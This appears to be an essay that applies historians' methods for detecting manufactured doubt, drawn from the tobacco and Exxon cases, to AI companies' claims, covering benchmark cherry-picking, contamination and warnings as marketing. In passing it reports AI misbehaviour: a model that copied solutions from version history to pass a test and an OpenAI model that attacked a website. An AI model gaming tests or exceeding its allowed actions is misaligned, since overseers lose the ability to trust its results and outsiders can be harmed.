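| Support friendly research | Fund work that serves the funder's goals | Rarely gave grants to anyone who knew much about tobacco and health |
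| Recruit distinguished scientists | Hire people for their expertise | Hired eminent sceptics, such as the geneticist Clarence Cook Little, to lend the industry their reputations |
| Create an echo chamber | Spread their results widely | Demanded equal airtime for "both sides" and paid for conferences whose papers escaped normal review |
| Attack unfavourable research | Criticise each other's methods | Accused Takeshi Hirayama, who had linked second-hand smoke to cancer, of statistical errors, although its own researchers had found his results correct |

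Funding research, hiring professors and criticising a rival study are not in themselves grounds for complaint against a company, so the list of strategies is a poor test for manufactured ignorance. Breast cancer charities, for example, also fund research that suits their goals. The list is more useful for deciding where to look for evidence, because each strategy leaves records, such as grant lists and contracts.

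Fernández Pinto finds the same strategies in the disputes over global warming, medicines and the 2008 financial crisis. One of her examples is Vioxx, a painkiller made by Merck. In a trial that began in 1999, patients on Vioxx had four times as many heart attacks as patients on Aleve, an older painkiller. Merck's scientists suggested that Aleve had protected its users, which would have made it far better for the heart than aspirin. The epidemiologist David Michaels questioned whether they honestly believed this.

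Companies have also manufactured agreement. The philosopher Inmaculada de Melo-Martín describes in *On the Harms of Agnotological Practices and How to Address Them* (2023) how drug makers promoted opioids in the 1990s. They minimised the risk of addiction, paid for publications and doctors' talks, and influenced clinical guidelines, until many doctors had a false confidence in the drugs. So the historians' methods apply to exaggerated promises as well as exaggerated doubts.

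### Comparing what a company knew with what it said

The most direct method is to compare a company's private documents with its public statements. Historians had long done this by reading texts, but Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes used quantitative analysis in *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023).

Supran and colleagues collected 32 internal documents that staff at the oil company Exxon, later ExxonMobil, wrote between 1977 and 2002, and 72 peer-reviewed publications by its scientists. Twelve of these documents forecast the earth's temperature based on assumptions about future greenhouse gases. They contained 16 projections, dating from 1977 to 2003, 12 of which came from models that company scientists had built or run. Supran and colleagues compared each projection with temperatures measured afterward, up to 2019 at the latest.

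When they compared the rate of warming per decade, 10 of the 16 projections agreed with the observations within the margin of error. When they compared the amount of warming for a given increase in the heat that greenhouse gases trap, which corrects for wrong guesses about future emissions, 12 of the 16 agreed. The company's forecasts averaged 0.20°C of warming per decade, give or take 0.04, and 18 forecasts by academic and government scientists averaged 0.19°C.

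They also gave each projection a skill score, which compares its typical error with the error of simply predicting no change:

skill = 1 − (error of the projection ÷ error of predicting no change)

A perfect forecast scores 100%, and a forecast less accurate than predicting no change scores below zero. ExxonMobil's projections averaged 67%. The projections that NASA scientist James Hansen presented to Congress in 1988 scored 38% to 66%, depending on the emissions he assumed.

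ExxonMobil's leaders publicly dismissed climate forecasts. Lee Raymond, the chief executive, wrote in 2000 that scientists did not understand the climate well enough "to make reasonable predictions". In 2013 his successor, Rex Tillerson, called climate models "not competent". Yet the company's own scientists had reported about as much uncertainty as outside researchers did, and their range of estimates excluded zero human-caused warming. A 1988 Exxon memo had recommended that the company "emphasize the uncertainty" in the science.

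This is very good evidence that the company knew one thing and told the public another, but it has some gaps. The most detailed internal forecasts date from the early 1980s, and although one of them circulated widely among managers, it did so 18 years before Raymond's statement. Five of the 12 documents were published papers, so other scientists could read ExxonMobil's forecasts, and the company relied on most people never doing so. A forecast that came true may also have deserved some doubt when it was new, although the company's own error margins largely address this concern.

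Supran and Oreskes disclose that they have given expert input to some of the lawsuits against oil companies, and Proctor has testified against the tobacco industry. Their involvement doesn't make the documents less genuine, but it is a reason to prefer findings that readers can check for themselves, such as the Exxon comparison, for which the documents and temperature records are public.

### Following the money

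Tracing payments can show who had an interest in a claim and who helped to spread it. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American campaign group, documented ExxonMobil's funding of several think tanks, and Greenpeace did the same for Koch Industries. Greenpeace also built an online tool for tracing ExxonMobil's money to particular think tanks and then to individual scientists.

A payment does not make a result false. De Melo-Martín points out that the sugar industry's research on dietary fat and heart disease in the 1960s and 1970s may well have been sound, although it drew attention away from sugar. (The philosophers Cailin O'Connor and James Weatherall have modelled how a propagandist can mislead people with nothing but true results.)

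Funding is stronger evidence of influence when results vary with the funder. Among articles from symposia on second-hand smoke, many of which the tobacco industry sponsored, 46% agreed with the industry's view, compared with 20% of peer-reviewed articles. Symposium authors were also much more likely to have ties to the industry (35% compared with 6%). Such a gap is good evidence that something other than the facts influenced the results, but it does not show which study went wrong or at what step.

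### Carrier's test

The philosopher Martin Carrier looks for the faulty step in the study itself, so he does not need an internal memo or proof of motive. He summarised this approach in *Agnotological Challenges* (2017) and developed it in a chapter of *Science and the Production of Ignorance* (2020), which he edited with Janet Kourany. His test compares the conclusions a study's design can support with those its authors draw or hint at. If the two differ and the authors do not acknowledge it, Carrier calls the study "false advertising".

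His main example is bisphenol A, a substance in many plastics that resembles the hormone oestrogen. Industry researchers tested whether low doses were harmful, using a strain of rat that critics described as rather insensitive to oestrogen. Such a test is a sensible way to avoid banning a harmless substance, because a substance that makes even these rats ill is probably harmful. But the researchers concluded that bisphenol A was safe for people, and healthy rats of this strain are weak evidence for that.

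The industry's researchers replied that their rats were a standard commercial strain, while their leading critic had used his own inbred strain, which might be oversensitive and no longer existed. Each side accused the other of breaking the rules. Carrier sides with the critic, because the researchers had to show that their rats responded normally before drawing a conclusion about safety, and they had not. Carrier's test therefore still depends on a technical judgement that specialists can dispute, but they can settle that dispute with experiments on rats, unlike a dispute about motives.

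The test also catches opponents of industry. In 2012 Gilles-Éric Séralini, who had long campaigned against genetically modified crops, reported more cancer in rats that ate genetically modified maize. He had chosen a number and strain of rats suited to a poisoning study, but a cancer study would have needed groups five times as large and a strain less prone to tumours. The journal retracted the paper, and a later version mentioned cancer only in passing.

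Openly lowering a standard is not false advertising. During the swine flu epidemic of 2009–10, European authorities approved vaccines after a shortened set of tests. They were wrong about the epidemic's severity, but they did not pretend to have run the full tests.

Because Carrier's test ignores motive, a careless researcher fails it as surely as a dishonest one. The test can therefore establish that a claim misleads, but historians need documents to determine whether somebody manufactured the confusion.

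### Objections to the method

Fernández Pinto, who is sympathetic to agnotology, points out that it contains hidden value judgements. Historians who call a belief "ignorance" assume that they know the truth, and those who say a company misused science assume a view of what science is for. Climate sceptics make a similar accusation against the other side, alleging that scientists and renewable energy companies exaggerate the danger to get public money. A historian who shares the politics of one side may not notice how similar the two accusations are.

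The best reply is to separate factual claims from moral judgements. Historians can check the record to see whether Exxon's scientists forecast 0.2°C of warming per decade, whatever anyone thinks of oil companies. If they also argue that the company owed the public that information, they are making a moral judgement, which they should state openly and defend.

De Melo-Martín and her fellow philosopher Kristen Intemann raise a more practical difficulty. A test for manufactured doubt can prevent harm only if it is reliable and works early, and de Melo-Martín argues that looking for bad faith fails on both counts. In the famous cases, proof of motive came long after the damage. The early warning signs are unreliable because honest scientists also have financial conflicts, address the public directly and criticise a theory without offering a better one. If journals or funders suppressed research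 because of these signs, they could silence legitimate dissent, especially from people the scientific establishment already ignores.

This is a good argument against using agnotology to decide who may speak, but a weaker one against using it to decide what to examine closely. De Melo-Martín accepts the second use where there is a bad record, as with tobacco companies. Part of the objection also doesn't apply to Carrier's test, since anyone can use the test on the day a study appears.

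She also doubts that false beliefs explain as much as historians suppose. People can accept climate science and still oppose climate policies they consider too expensive or unfair. In one survey, 77% of Germans considered climate change a global emergency, but only 44% fully agreed that each person is responsible for behaving in a climate-friendly way. So even when a company clearly set out to confuse people, a historian needs separate evidence that the confusion changed people's behavior.

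Another worry is that the best evidence exists only for organisations that somebody sued. Most of the tobacco papers became public through litigation, decades late. The cases that historians can prove may therefore be unrepresentative, and a company that wrote little down will look more innocent than one with good archives. But some discoveries did not depend on lawsuits. Ochsner spotted the bias in the tobacco grants from public information within a year. Journalists revealed the Exxon memos in 2015, and some of the documents that Supran and colleagues used came from an archive that ExxonMobil provides.

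### Does the method work for AI?

The sociologist Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, thinks AI companies have refined the tactics of the tobacco and fossil fuel industries. Society + Technology at UW's *Tech Policy Lab's Distinguished Lecture emphasizes policies can offset AI's agnotology* (2025) reports a talk in which she compared the industries. She calls the result "algorithmic agnotology". She defines it as exploiting technical complexity to obscure accountability and to make it seem natural that nobody can understand these systems, in the abstract of a later lecture published by Harvard University as *The 2026 History of Science Frederick A. Jakobiec Public Lecture*.

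Nelson's argument depends on distinguishing epistemic uncertainty, which more research could remove, from stochastic uncertainty, which concerns things that are inherently unknowable. She argues that companies blur the two, so that what they keep secret looks unknowable. *when the black box problem becomes the default message* (2026), a blog post about another of her talks, gives examples of what companies know and keep to themselves, including unpublished research, internal monitoring logs and the findings of red teams (people a developer asks to make its model misbehave).

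Nobody can predict exactly which words a chatbot will produce next, because most chatbots choose partly at random among likely words. But researchers can measure how often it makes false statements on a given set of questions, if someone funds the work. And OpenAI already knows how many questions are in its own hallucination test. A company that answers a question about its own test by talking about mysterious "black boxes" is presenting a secret as something unknown. If it has never run the test, its ignorance is closer to Proctor's example of the neglected plants, and the remedy is research, because there is nothing to disclose.

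Nelson's evidence consists of company statements, media coverage and scholarly literature. These sources are enough to describe how companies talk about uncertainty, but they cannot prove that a company knew the answer to a particular question when it claimed not to. AI companies have also sometimes acted differently from the tobacco industry. The tobacco committee avoided the question that mattered, but after one of OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face's website, OpenAI built a test of that behaviour and published the results.

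A bigger difference between AI and the classic cases is that the science of AI risk is not settled. Supran and colleagues could check Exxon's forecasts against measured temperatures, but nobody can yet check most forecasts about AI against outcomes. Neither doubting nor expecting an AI catastrophe contradicts an established result. However, the tobacco campaign also began before the science was complete, and historians could judge it later because the records had survived. For now, the method works best on narrow facts that are already settled, such as how a company ran a test.

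Few internal documents from AI companies are public. Leaks, whistleblowers and lawsuits have revealed some, but nothing comparable to the tobacco archives, so historians can rarely show what a company's leaders had read before they made a claim. A company's own publications sometimes provide the missing evidence, as OpenAI's post about its ARC-AGI-3 settings did.

Unlike tobacco executives, the heads of leading AI companies publicly warn about the dangers of their own technology. In *Thick Alignment and the Future of AI Governance* (2026), a podcast conversation with Caroline Green, Nelson blames some of the public's mistrust on companies that released a product and then announced that it might drive humanity extinct. She describes the scientists involved as well-meaning but lacking self-awareness, and does not accuse them of a plot. Whether or not such warnings help to sell AI, they make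 it harder to identify a motive, because the same company can gain from alarm about future models and from reassurance about the current one.

Carrier's test still applies despite these differences, because it needs neither a settled science nor a leaked memo. Astra's clean record in the evaluation based on the Hugging Face attack can show that it behaves better than its predecessor in similar situations, but not that it is reliable everywhere. The launch announcement on its own therefore comes close to false advertising, while the expanded system card closes the gap between the evaluation's design and the conclusion drawn from it. Carrier's test applies equally to a critic who concludes that a chatbot cannot reason after watching it fail at a few puzzles.

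### A checklist for AI claims

Six questions cover most of what the historians' methods can establish. The answers below are for OpenAI's comparison of Astra and Sol on ARC-AGI-3.

1. **What did the speaker know?** Five weeks before the launch, OpenAI had published a post explaining that two settings tripled Sol's score.
2. **What did the speaker say?** The announcement gave 99.9% for Astra, with those settings, and 7.8% for Sol, without them.
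3. **Who gained?** OpenAI did, since it was trying to regain the lead from its rivals and was considering a stock market listing.
4. **By what mechanism?** The headline comparison mixed two sets of test conditions, and the explanation was in a footnote.
5. **With what effect?** At least one news outlet, The Next Web, repeated the comparison without the caveat. Nobody has measured what readers or investors concluded from it.
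6. **Which innocent explanation remains?** OpenAI may have wanted to present Astra with the features its customers would use, and 7.8% was Sol's score on ARC Prize's standard harness. That would explain the choice of both numbers, but not why OpenAI left out the score that Sol had reached with the same settings.

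## How true results can mislead: selective reporting of tests

Selective reporting means publishing true results chosen so that together they mislead. OpenAI's comparison of Astra with Sol contained no false numbers but was still misleading. The tobacco industry used real results in a similar way in 1954, when its research committee sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policymakers a pamphlet that stressed favourable studies and questioned the others.

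Historians can document the pamphlet, but they cannot observe how the 1950s would have gone without it. In *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, the philosophers Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018) therefore simulated the same debate with and without a propagandist.

### A propagandist who never lies

The scientists in the simulation choose between two actions, such as using an old drug or a new one. Everyone knows that the old drug works half the time. The new drug could work slightly more or slightly less often than that, and in fact it works slightly more often. Each scientist starts with a random opinion about which drug is better. Those who favour the new drug try it a fixed number of times and share the results with colleagues, while those who favour the old drug learn nothing new from using it. After each round, everyone revises their opinion by Bayes' rule, the formula for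 how far evidence should shift a belief.

Policymakers run no trials. They start out doubting the new drug, listen to some of the scientists, and revise their opinions by the same rule the scientists use. A propagandist sees every result and shows the policymakers only those that make the new drug look worse.

Suppose that each study has ten trials, that the new drug really works 60% of the time, and that the rival hypothesis is 40%. If a study records k successes, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds on the true hypothesis by

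(0.6^k × 0.4^(10−k)) ÷ (0.4^k × 0.6^(10−k)) = 1.5^(2k−10)

| Successes in ten trials | How often this happens | Effect on the odds that the new drug is better |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or fewer | 5.5% | Divides them by 5 or more |
| 4 | 11.1% | Divides them by 2.25 |
| 5 | 20.1% | None |
| 6 | 25.1% | Multiplies them by 2.25 |
| 7 or more | 38.2% | Multiplies them by 5 or more |

About one study in six points the wrong way by chance. If 30 scientists run one study each, the propagandist can expect five misleading studies, typically three with four successes each and two with three successes each. Together, these five studies divide the odds that the new drug is better by 1.5^14, or about 290. A policymaker who started at even odds and saw only those five would put the chance that the new drug is better at about 0.3%. If the same policymaker saw all 30, they would typically put the odds in its favour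 at tens of billions to one.

In the simulation, policymakers also hear from some scientists directly. An average study multiplies the odds by 1.5^2, so it takes seven average studies to cancel the propagandist's five studies.

All five studies were done honestly, and the policymaker's arithmetic is correct. The policymaker's mistake is to ignore that the propagandist chose which studies to share. If the policymaker knew that there were 30 studies and that the propagandist had shared every unfavourable one, the same five would be evidence in the drug's favour, because a worse drug would have produced about 19 unfavourable studies.

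### Small studies and independent funding

Under many settings, the simulated scientists settled on the truth while the policymakers became nearly certain of the opposite. Policymakers were harder to fool when the new drug was much better than the old one, when they listened to more scientists, and when the studies were larger. With a true success rate of 60%, a single trial misleads 40% of the time, a ten-trial study 17%, and a hundred-trial study less than 2%, so when studies were large enough, the propagandist had almost no misleading results to pass on.

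In a second version, the propagandist paid for studies and published only the unfavourable ones. The best tactic was to make each study as small as possible. Someone who runs 1,000 trials as one study will almost certainly find that the new drug is better. If they run the same trials as 1,000 separate studies, about 400 will fail, and they can publish only those.

Paying for more independent research always helped against a propagandist who could publish only their own studies, but it often backfired against one who passed on other people's. If policymakers kept listening to the same number of scientists, the extra scientists mostly gave the propagandist more misleading results to share. Weatherall and colleagues therefore recommend spending a fixed research budget on a few large studies, or having scientists pool small ones before publishing. Independence does not prevent selection. The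 tobacco industry supported Wilhelm Hueper, whose sound research on asbestos and lung cancer was useful to companies that wanted to talk about causes other than cigarettes.

The simulated policymakers never question why everything they get from one source points the same way, though real ones could. They also start out sceptical, and the results cover only runs in which the scientists reached the truth, which meant dropping up to 10% of runs. The simulation shows that a campaign could work without a single lie, but not how much of the delay in regulating tobacco was due to such a campaign.

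A drug trial with ten patients is also much noisier than an AI benchmark with hundreds of questions. But a developer can choose among model versions, test settings, benchmarks and dates, and each choice gives it another chance to find a flattering result.

### The best of many equal models

If a company trains several equally good versions of a model and publishes only the highest score, that score will on average be too high, because each version's score differs from its true quality by a random error. The typical size of this error is called the standard error. For two versions with normally distributed errors, the published score will be too high by an average of 1/√π, or about 0.56, standard errors. Statistical tables give the figures for more versions.

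| Equal versions tested | Average excess, in standard errors | Excess in points if the standard error is 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 15 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 20 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 22 |

The excess grows slowly with the number of versions and shrinks as the test gets longer, because quadrupling the number of questions halves the standard error. Anyone who wants a model to look bad can publish the worst of several runs, which understates the model's ability by the same amount.

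If the versions differ in quality, picking the top scorer also tends to pick a better model. Its score still slightly overstates its ability, so a careful company would test it again on new questions.

### The dispute over Chatbot Arena

LMArena runs Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard on which visitors type a question, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical method turns the votes into ratings. A model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of the votes between them.

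*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about two million of these contests, involving 243 models from 42 providers. The researchers also collected their own sample of contests between January and March 2025 to look for unreleased models. In the run-up to Meta's Llama 4 release, they found 27 private versions from Meta, ten from Google and none from academic laboratories. A company could test many versions and withdraw the ones it did not want.

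To measure the benefit, the researchers entered the same model twice under different names. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four models from other developers in between. They then entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* attributes the gap between the two identical copies' scores to ordinary noise, because their margins of error overlapped. That is true, but it does not answer the criticism, because a company exploits noise when it publishes the higher of two scores.

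The operators had a stronger case about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues had also run a simulation, and their paper reports a gain of about 100 points from testing ten versions in one place and about 50 points from testing 20 in another. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note from the operators' side, objects that the simulation drew scores from a bell curve whose width the researchers had picked, and that it didn't separate gains from luck from gains from choosing a better version. LMArena's own simulation put the gain from luck at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking as new votes come in.

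That figure fits the table above if the standard error is about five points. The margins of error in Singh and colleagues' experiment imply a standard error closer to ten, which would mean a gain of about 20 points from 27 equal versions. A model with a 20-point lead wins only about 53% of the votes against a rival, but on a crowded leaderboard that lead can move it above several others. The gain is also largest at launch, when journalists are writing about the model. LMArena promised that if a company had tested more than ten versions at once, it would mark the score as "provisional" until 2,000 fresh votes had arrived.

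Collecting new votes does not correct for a developer tuning its model to voters' preferences. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all Arena data. When the researchers trained a model on a mixture with 70% Arena data, its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena replied that an AI judge, not people, scores that test. Both sides have a stake in the dispute, since several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and LMArena's business depends on trust in the leaderboard.

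LMArena also denied giving large companies special treatment. It had published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024, and said any provider could submit as many versions as its capacity allowed. Such a rule can still favour companies that can afford to train 27 versions.

### Testing one version and releasing another

Meta's highly ranked Llama 4 entry on the LMArena leaderboard was not the version that people could download. LMArena said Meta should have made clearer that it had customised the tested model "to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). The entry was named "Experimental", but most readers of the leaderboard would not understand from this that the model was different from the public one.

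Yann LeCun later admitted that Meta had "fudged" its Llama 4 results. Branford and Kraft (2026), in *The Benchmark Trap*, quote him as saying that the team used different models for different benchmarks. Suppose one version scores 80% on coding and 60% on conversation, and another scores 60% and 80%. A company that publishes the better score for each test reports 80% on both, although each version averages only 70%.

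Giving models unequal conditions has a similar effect. A model that solves a problem half the time will solve it at least once in three attempts 87.5% of the time. If its maker counts the best of three attempts but gives an equally capable rival only one, the rival will look much worse. Scores can also depend on the testing framework. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports that the programming scores of OpenAI's o1 model varied widely between frameworks in one independent study. Asterisk's *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* sensibly suggests that a large gap between two models probably reflects a real difference, while differences in method or selective reporting often outweigh a small one.

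Demonstrations allow even more selection than benchmarks, because the audience sees one attempt. If a robot succeeds at a task one time in ten, a company that films 20 attempts has an 88% chance of recording at least one success. A clip of that success shows that the robot can do the task, but viewers may assume that it usually succeeds. Editing can also make a system look more capable. In December 2023 Google released a video in which its Gemini model seemed to chat with someone about objects on a table as they moved, but Google had prompted the model with still images and text. The video's description disclosed that Google had shortened the delays and the answers, and a separate post explained the prompting, but few viewers were likely to look for this information.

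### Which scores companies publish

A company can mislead customers without manipulating any test by choosing which tests to mention. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) examines all 231 benchmarks that 11 developers mentioned when announcing 139 models released in 2025. Of these benchmarks, 63.2% were used by only one developer and 38.5% appeared in the announcement of only one model, so a customer comparing two companies would often find no test in common.

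Developers also described the same test differently. LiveCodeBench was designed to measure programming, but only 53.7% of the announcements that used it presented it that way. Others listed it under "reasoning", and xAI at one point called it a test of "Cost-efficient Intelligence". Developers made or helped make 36 of the benchmarks on which they reported their own models' scores, and OpenAI made ten of them.

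Baack and colleagues conclude that these benchmarks serve largely as marketing. Their data fit that conclusion, but also more ordinary explanations. Companies replace tests that have become too easy, and a developer that specialises in programming will naturally report programming tests. The study covers announcements but not the more detailed system cards. It also has no data on scores that companies obtained but did not publish, which would be the best evidence of selection.

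Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) looked for indirect evidence of inflated scores in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They used 1,324 scores to estimate a single ability level for each of 179 models, then compared estimates from benchmarks that companies optimise for with estimates from other benchmarks. If companies were inflating their scores on the first group, models should appear more capable there. They found no statistically significant sign of this. Google DeepMind paid for the study and employs two of its researchers, and a method that pools many companies could miss inflation by one of them. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that selective reporting accounts for much of the overall progress in AI.

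The same study found that Anthropic's models did better than their general ability predicted on a programming test and worse on a test of locating photographs, while Google's did the reverse. Each company can therefore choose true scores that favour it without any dishonest testing.

### When the model has already seen the questions

A test score is supposed to indicate how a model will do on new problems. If the test questions or their answers were in the model's training data, which researchers call contamination, it may simply remember them. Contamination can happen by accident, because developers train on huge amounts of public text and many benchmarks are public.

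SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real bugs from open-source software projects. A model has to write a fix for each bug, which hidden tests check. OpenAI published this version in 2024 after engineers screened it, and most of the industry adopted it. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it and explained why in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

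The company had used one model to question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about the tasks. All three could reproduce the original human fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. In one task, the hidden tests required a setting named "edit_only" that the instructions did not clearly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned the setting and the approximate software version that introduced it.

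The audit also found faults that could make scores too low. OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently. The engineers found serious faults, such as tests that rejected correct repairs, in 59.4% of these problems, or about 82 of the full set of 500. A model that had memorised nothing might therefore have been unable to score much above 84%. The best published score was then 80.9%, and a reader could not tell whether a model with that score was nearly perfect or had remembered some of the answers.

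OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew that advice too in July 2026. The leading models' pass rate on it had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. Even on its lower count, 27.4%, a model could not reach 80.3% without passing some broken tasks. Lenient tests explain part of this, and copying explains some of the rest. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

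OpenAI has a stake in its verdict on these tests because it competes on them. But *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reports an independent audit of the whole set, which judged 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. The broken tasks were already there when the best models scored 23.3%, so they cannot explain most of the rise since then, although copying may explain some of it.

A flawed benchmark can still yield an accurate score. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, reports in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* that it reproduced OpenAI's published result for GPT-5.4. This confirms that OpenAI reported the number correctly, but not that the number measures programming ability. Reproducing results is still useful because outside researchers have got lower scores than developers on some benchmarks, as *GardenBench* (2026) notes.

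### How selection makes a system look weak

A low score can mislead just as easily. Someone who wanted to understate Sol's abilities could have truthfully quoted its lower ARC-AGI-3 score and left out the higher one.

Developers can benefit from understating a model's ability when a test measures something dangerous. A company that asks its model about biological weapons with one simple prompt can truthfully report that the model did badly, although a determined user might get much more out of it. Such tests set only a lower bound on ability. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), which compares developers' reports with a reporting standard, finds that many give only basic information about how hard the testers tried to draw out the model's abilities. Without more detail, readers cannot judge how far the model's true ability exceeds that bound. The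 study acknowledges that companies may withhold some details, such as sample questions, for security reasons.

Results also go out of date. Someone who quoted the 23.3% on SWE-Bench Pro eight months later would have been citing an accurate score for models that were no longer the best. Slow publication causes this even when nobody intends to mislead, because researchers test the models available when they begin, and readers see the results after newer models have come out. The fault lies with whoever leaves out the date and the model's name and presents the result as a fact about "AI".

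### Telling strategy from haste and error

None of these patterns proves a plan to mislead. The Decoder reports that a model named IQuest-Coder found a bug in its test and read existing solutions from a project's version history. Its high score drew much attention for several days before the flaw became widely known. Sarita Rosenstock (2023) warns in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* against reading intentions into signals. Carrier's test suits such cases because it ignores motive.

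People tend to recheck results that disappoint them and accept results that please them, so engineers are more likely to look for a fault in a test when their model scores badly. Published errors will therefore lean in the company's favour even if everyone involved is honest. If each error independently had an even chance of favouring the company, the chance of eight flattering errors in a row would be one in 256, but this bias makes such a run more likely. A run of flattering errors is a good reason to ask for the company's records, but on its own it is weak evidence of deceit.

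Better evidence comes from what the company knew and what it did after learning of the problem. OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro itself and publicly retracted the recommendation five months later, which looks like a corrected error. Its conduct over FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, looks worse. According to Branford and Kraft, OpenAI paid for the benchmark's creation and agreed with its maker, Epoch AI, to keep the partnership secret until OpenAI announced its o3 model with a FrontierMath score. OpenAI had promised only verbally not to train on the problems. Branford and Kraft think this undermines the idea of evaluation. The secrecy was deliberate and deprived readers of a fact they needed, but it does not show that OpenAI trained on the problems or that the score was too high.

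Meta's 27 private versions would not prove a strategy either, because developers commonly finish with several candidate models that are good at different things and have to choose one, as Singh and colleagues acknowledge. LeCun's account of using different models for different benchmarks is stronger evidence. Nobody does that by accident, though someone in a hurry might not have thought of it as deception.

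## Are warnings of danger a sales method?

AI developers regularly warn that a model could help criminals, or that a later one could kill everybody. Their reason for publicising these dangers is less obvious than their reason for publishing their best test scores, but some commentators think the warnings are advertising too.

Their suspicion is related to an older idea, "criti-hype". Lee Vinsel, a professor of science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word in a 2021 essay, and Vice called it "a kind of techno doomerism". Vinsel objected to critics who accept a company's inflated claims but call the result frightening instead of wonderful. Belshaw's *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug* connects the idea with the writer Cory Doctorow's mockery of the "mind-control ray" that Mark Zuckerberg promotes to investors. Zuckerberg's company, Meta, sells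 advertising, so a critic who warns that its adverts control people's minds is repeating its sales pitch.

A warning is criti-hype only if it repeats an exaggerated claim. Someone who warns that a chainsaw can cut off a leg is not marketing chainsaws. Whether warnings about AI are criti-hype therefore depends partly on what AI can do.

### The argument and its premises

In 2026 several writers applied the idea to the companies' own warnings. Serazio (2026), a professor of communication, does so in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*. He argues that companies hoping for trillion-dollar stock market listings need to be selling the most powerful technology in history, and that nothing sounds more powerful than a technology that could end civilisation. If AI can do that, he jokes, it can "surely handle some work emails".

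In *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, an article for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Kayser-Bril (2026) contrasts AI executives with cigarette makers, who asked for more evidence of present harm. AI executives instead talk about future catastrophe, which he thinks distracts politicians from present harm. Kherroubi Garcia (2026), in *Tech Futures*, traces the use of warnings as a sales method to "fear, uncertainty and doubt", a 1970s phrase for how IBM's sales staff scared customers away from a rival's computers.

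Their case has roughly four premises:

1. A warning that a product is dangerous makes it look powerful.
2. Looking powerful brings a company money and attention.
3. Companies know this.
4. The evidence of danger is too thin to explain the warnings in any other way.

Whether a warning flatters a product depends on the danger. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that the hacking skill of Anthropic's Mythos model was a by-product of general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. A customer who hears that the model is a good hacker can therefore reasonably infer that it is a good programmer. Other warnings don't help sell the product. Anthropic admits in its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos that the model's rare misbehaviour "can be very concerning", and a bank would not want to hear that about software it plans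 to run on its own systems.

Kayser-Bril notes that the nuclear power industry always played down the risk of catastrophe. He uses this to show how unusual the AI companies are, but it is also a reason to doubt that talk of catastrophe normally sells anything. Someone who thinks the warnings are a sales method could answer that models capable of more harm can usually do more useful work as well, whereas a more dangerous reactor doesn't produce better electricity.

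The evidence that fear brings in money rests mostly on timing. Marcus, in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, points out that Anthropic's valuation rose sharply after the company announced Mythos in April 2026. But that announcement combined a warning with news of a much stronger model, and investors would have paid for the stronger model without the warning. *Sam Altman's second thoughts*, a Platformer column whose author has a fiancé at Anthropic, put the company's annualised revenue at $30 billion the week after the announcement. Nearly all of that must have come from models that ordinary customers could already buy. Nobody seems to have separated the effect of a warning from the effect of the ability it describes.

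Warnings can also make the public dislike the AI industry. Platformer cites a survey in which most voters thought AI was advancing too quickly, and argues that the heads of the AI companies helped to create this dislike.

There is evidence that AI companies know a warning can work as publicity. According to Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (2026), Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the restricted release of Mythos "clearly incredible marketing". He compared it to announcing a bomb and then selling people a bomb shelter for $100 million. But OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, told her staff that Anthropic's story was "built on fear" and that OpenAI's positive message would win. If fear were a reliable way to sell AI, she would presumably have wanted to use it too.

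Knowing that a statement helps you is also different from making it for that reason. Historians of tobacco had the "doubt is our product" memo as evidence of motive, but nothing comparable has come out of an AI company. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, quotes a *New Yorker* report about a private meeting at OpenAI in 2017, when Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, worked there. Amodei hired a policy adviser, Page Hedley, who showed executives a plan for avoiding a "catastrophic" arms race between AI developers. Hedley recalls that Greg Brockman kept asking how they would raise more money. This is one man's memory of one company nine years ago, but it suggests that the warning was sincere enough to produce a plan, and that the executive most interested in money saw no use for it.

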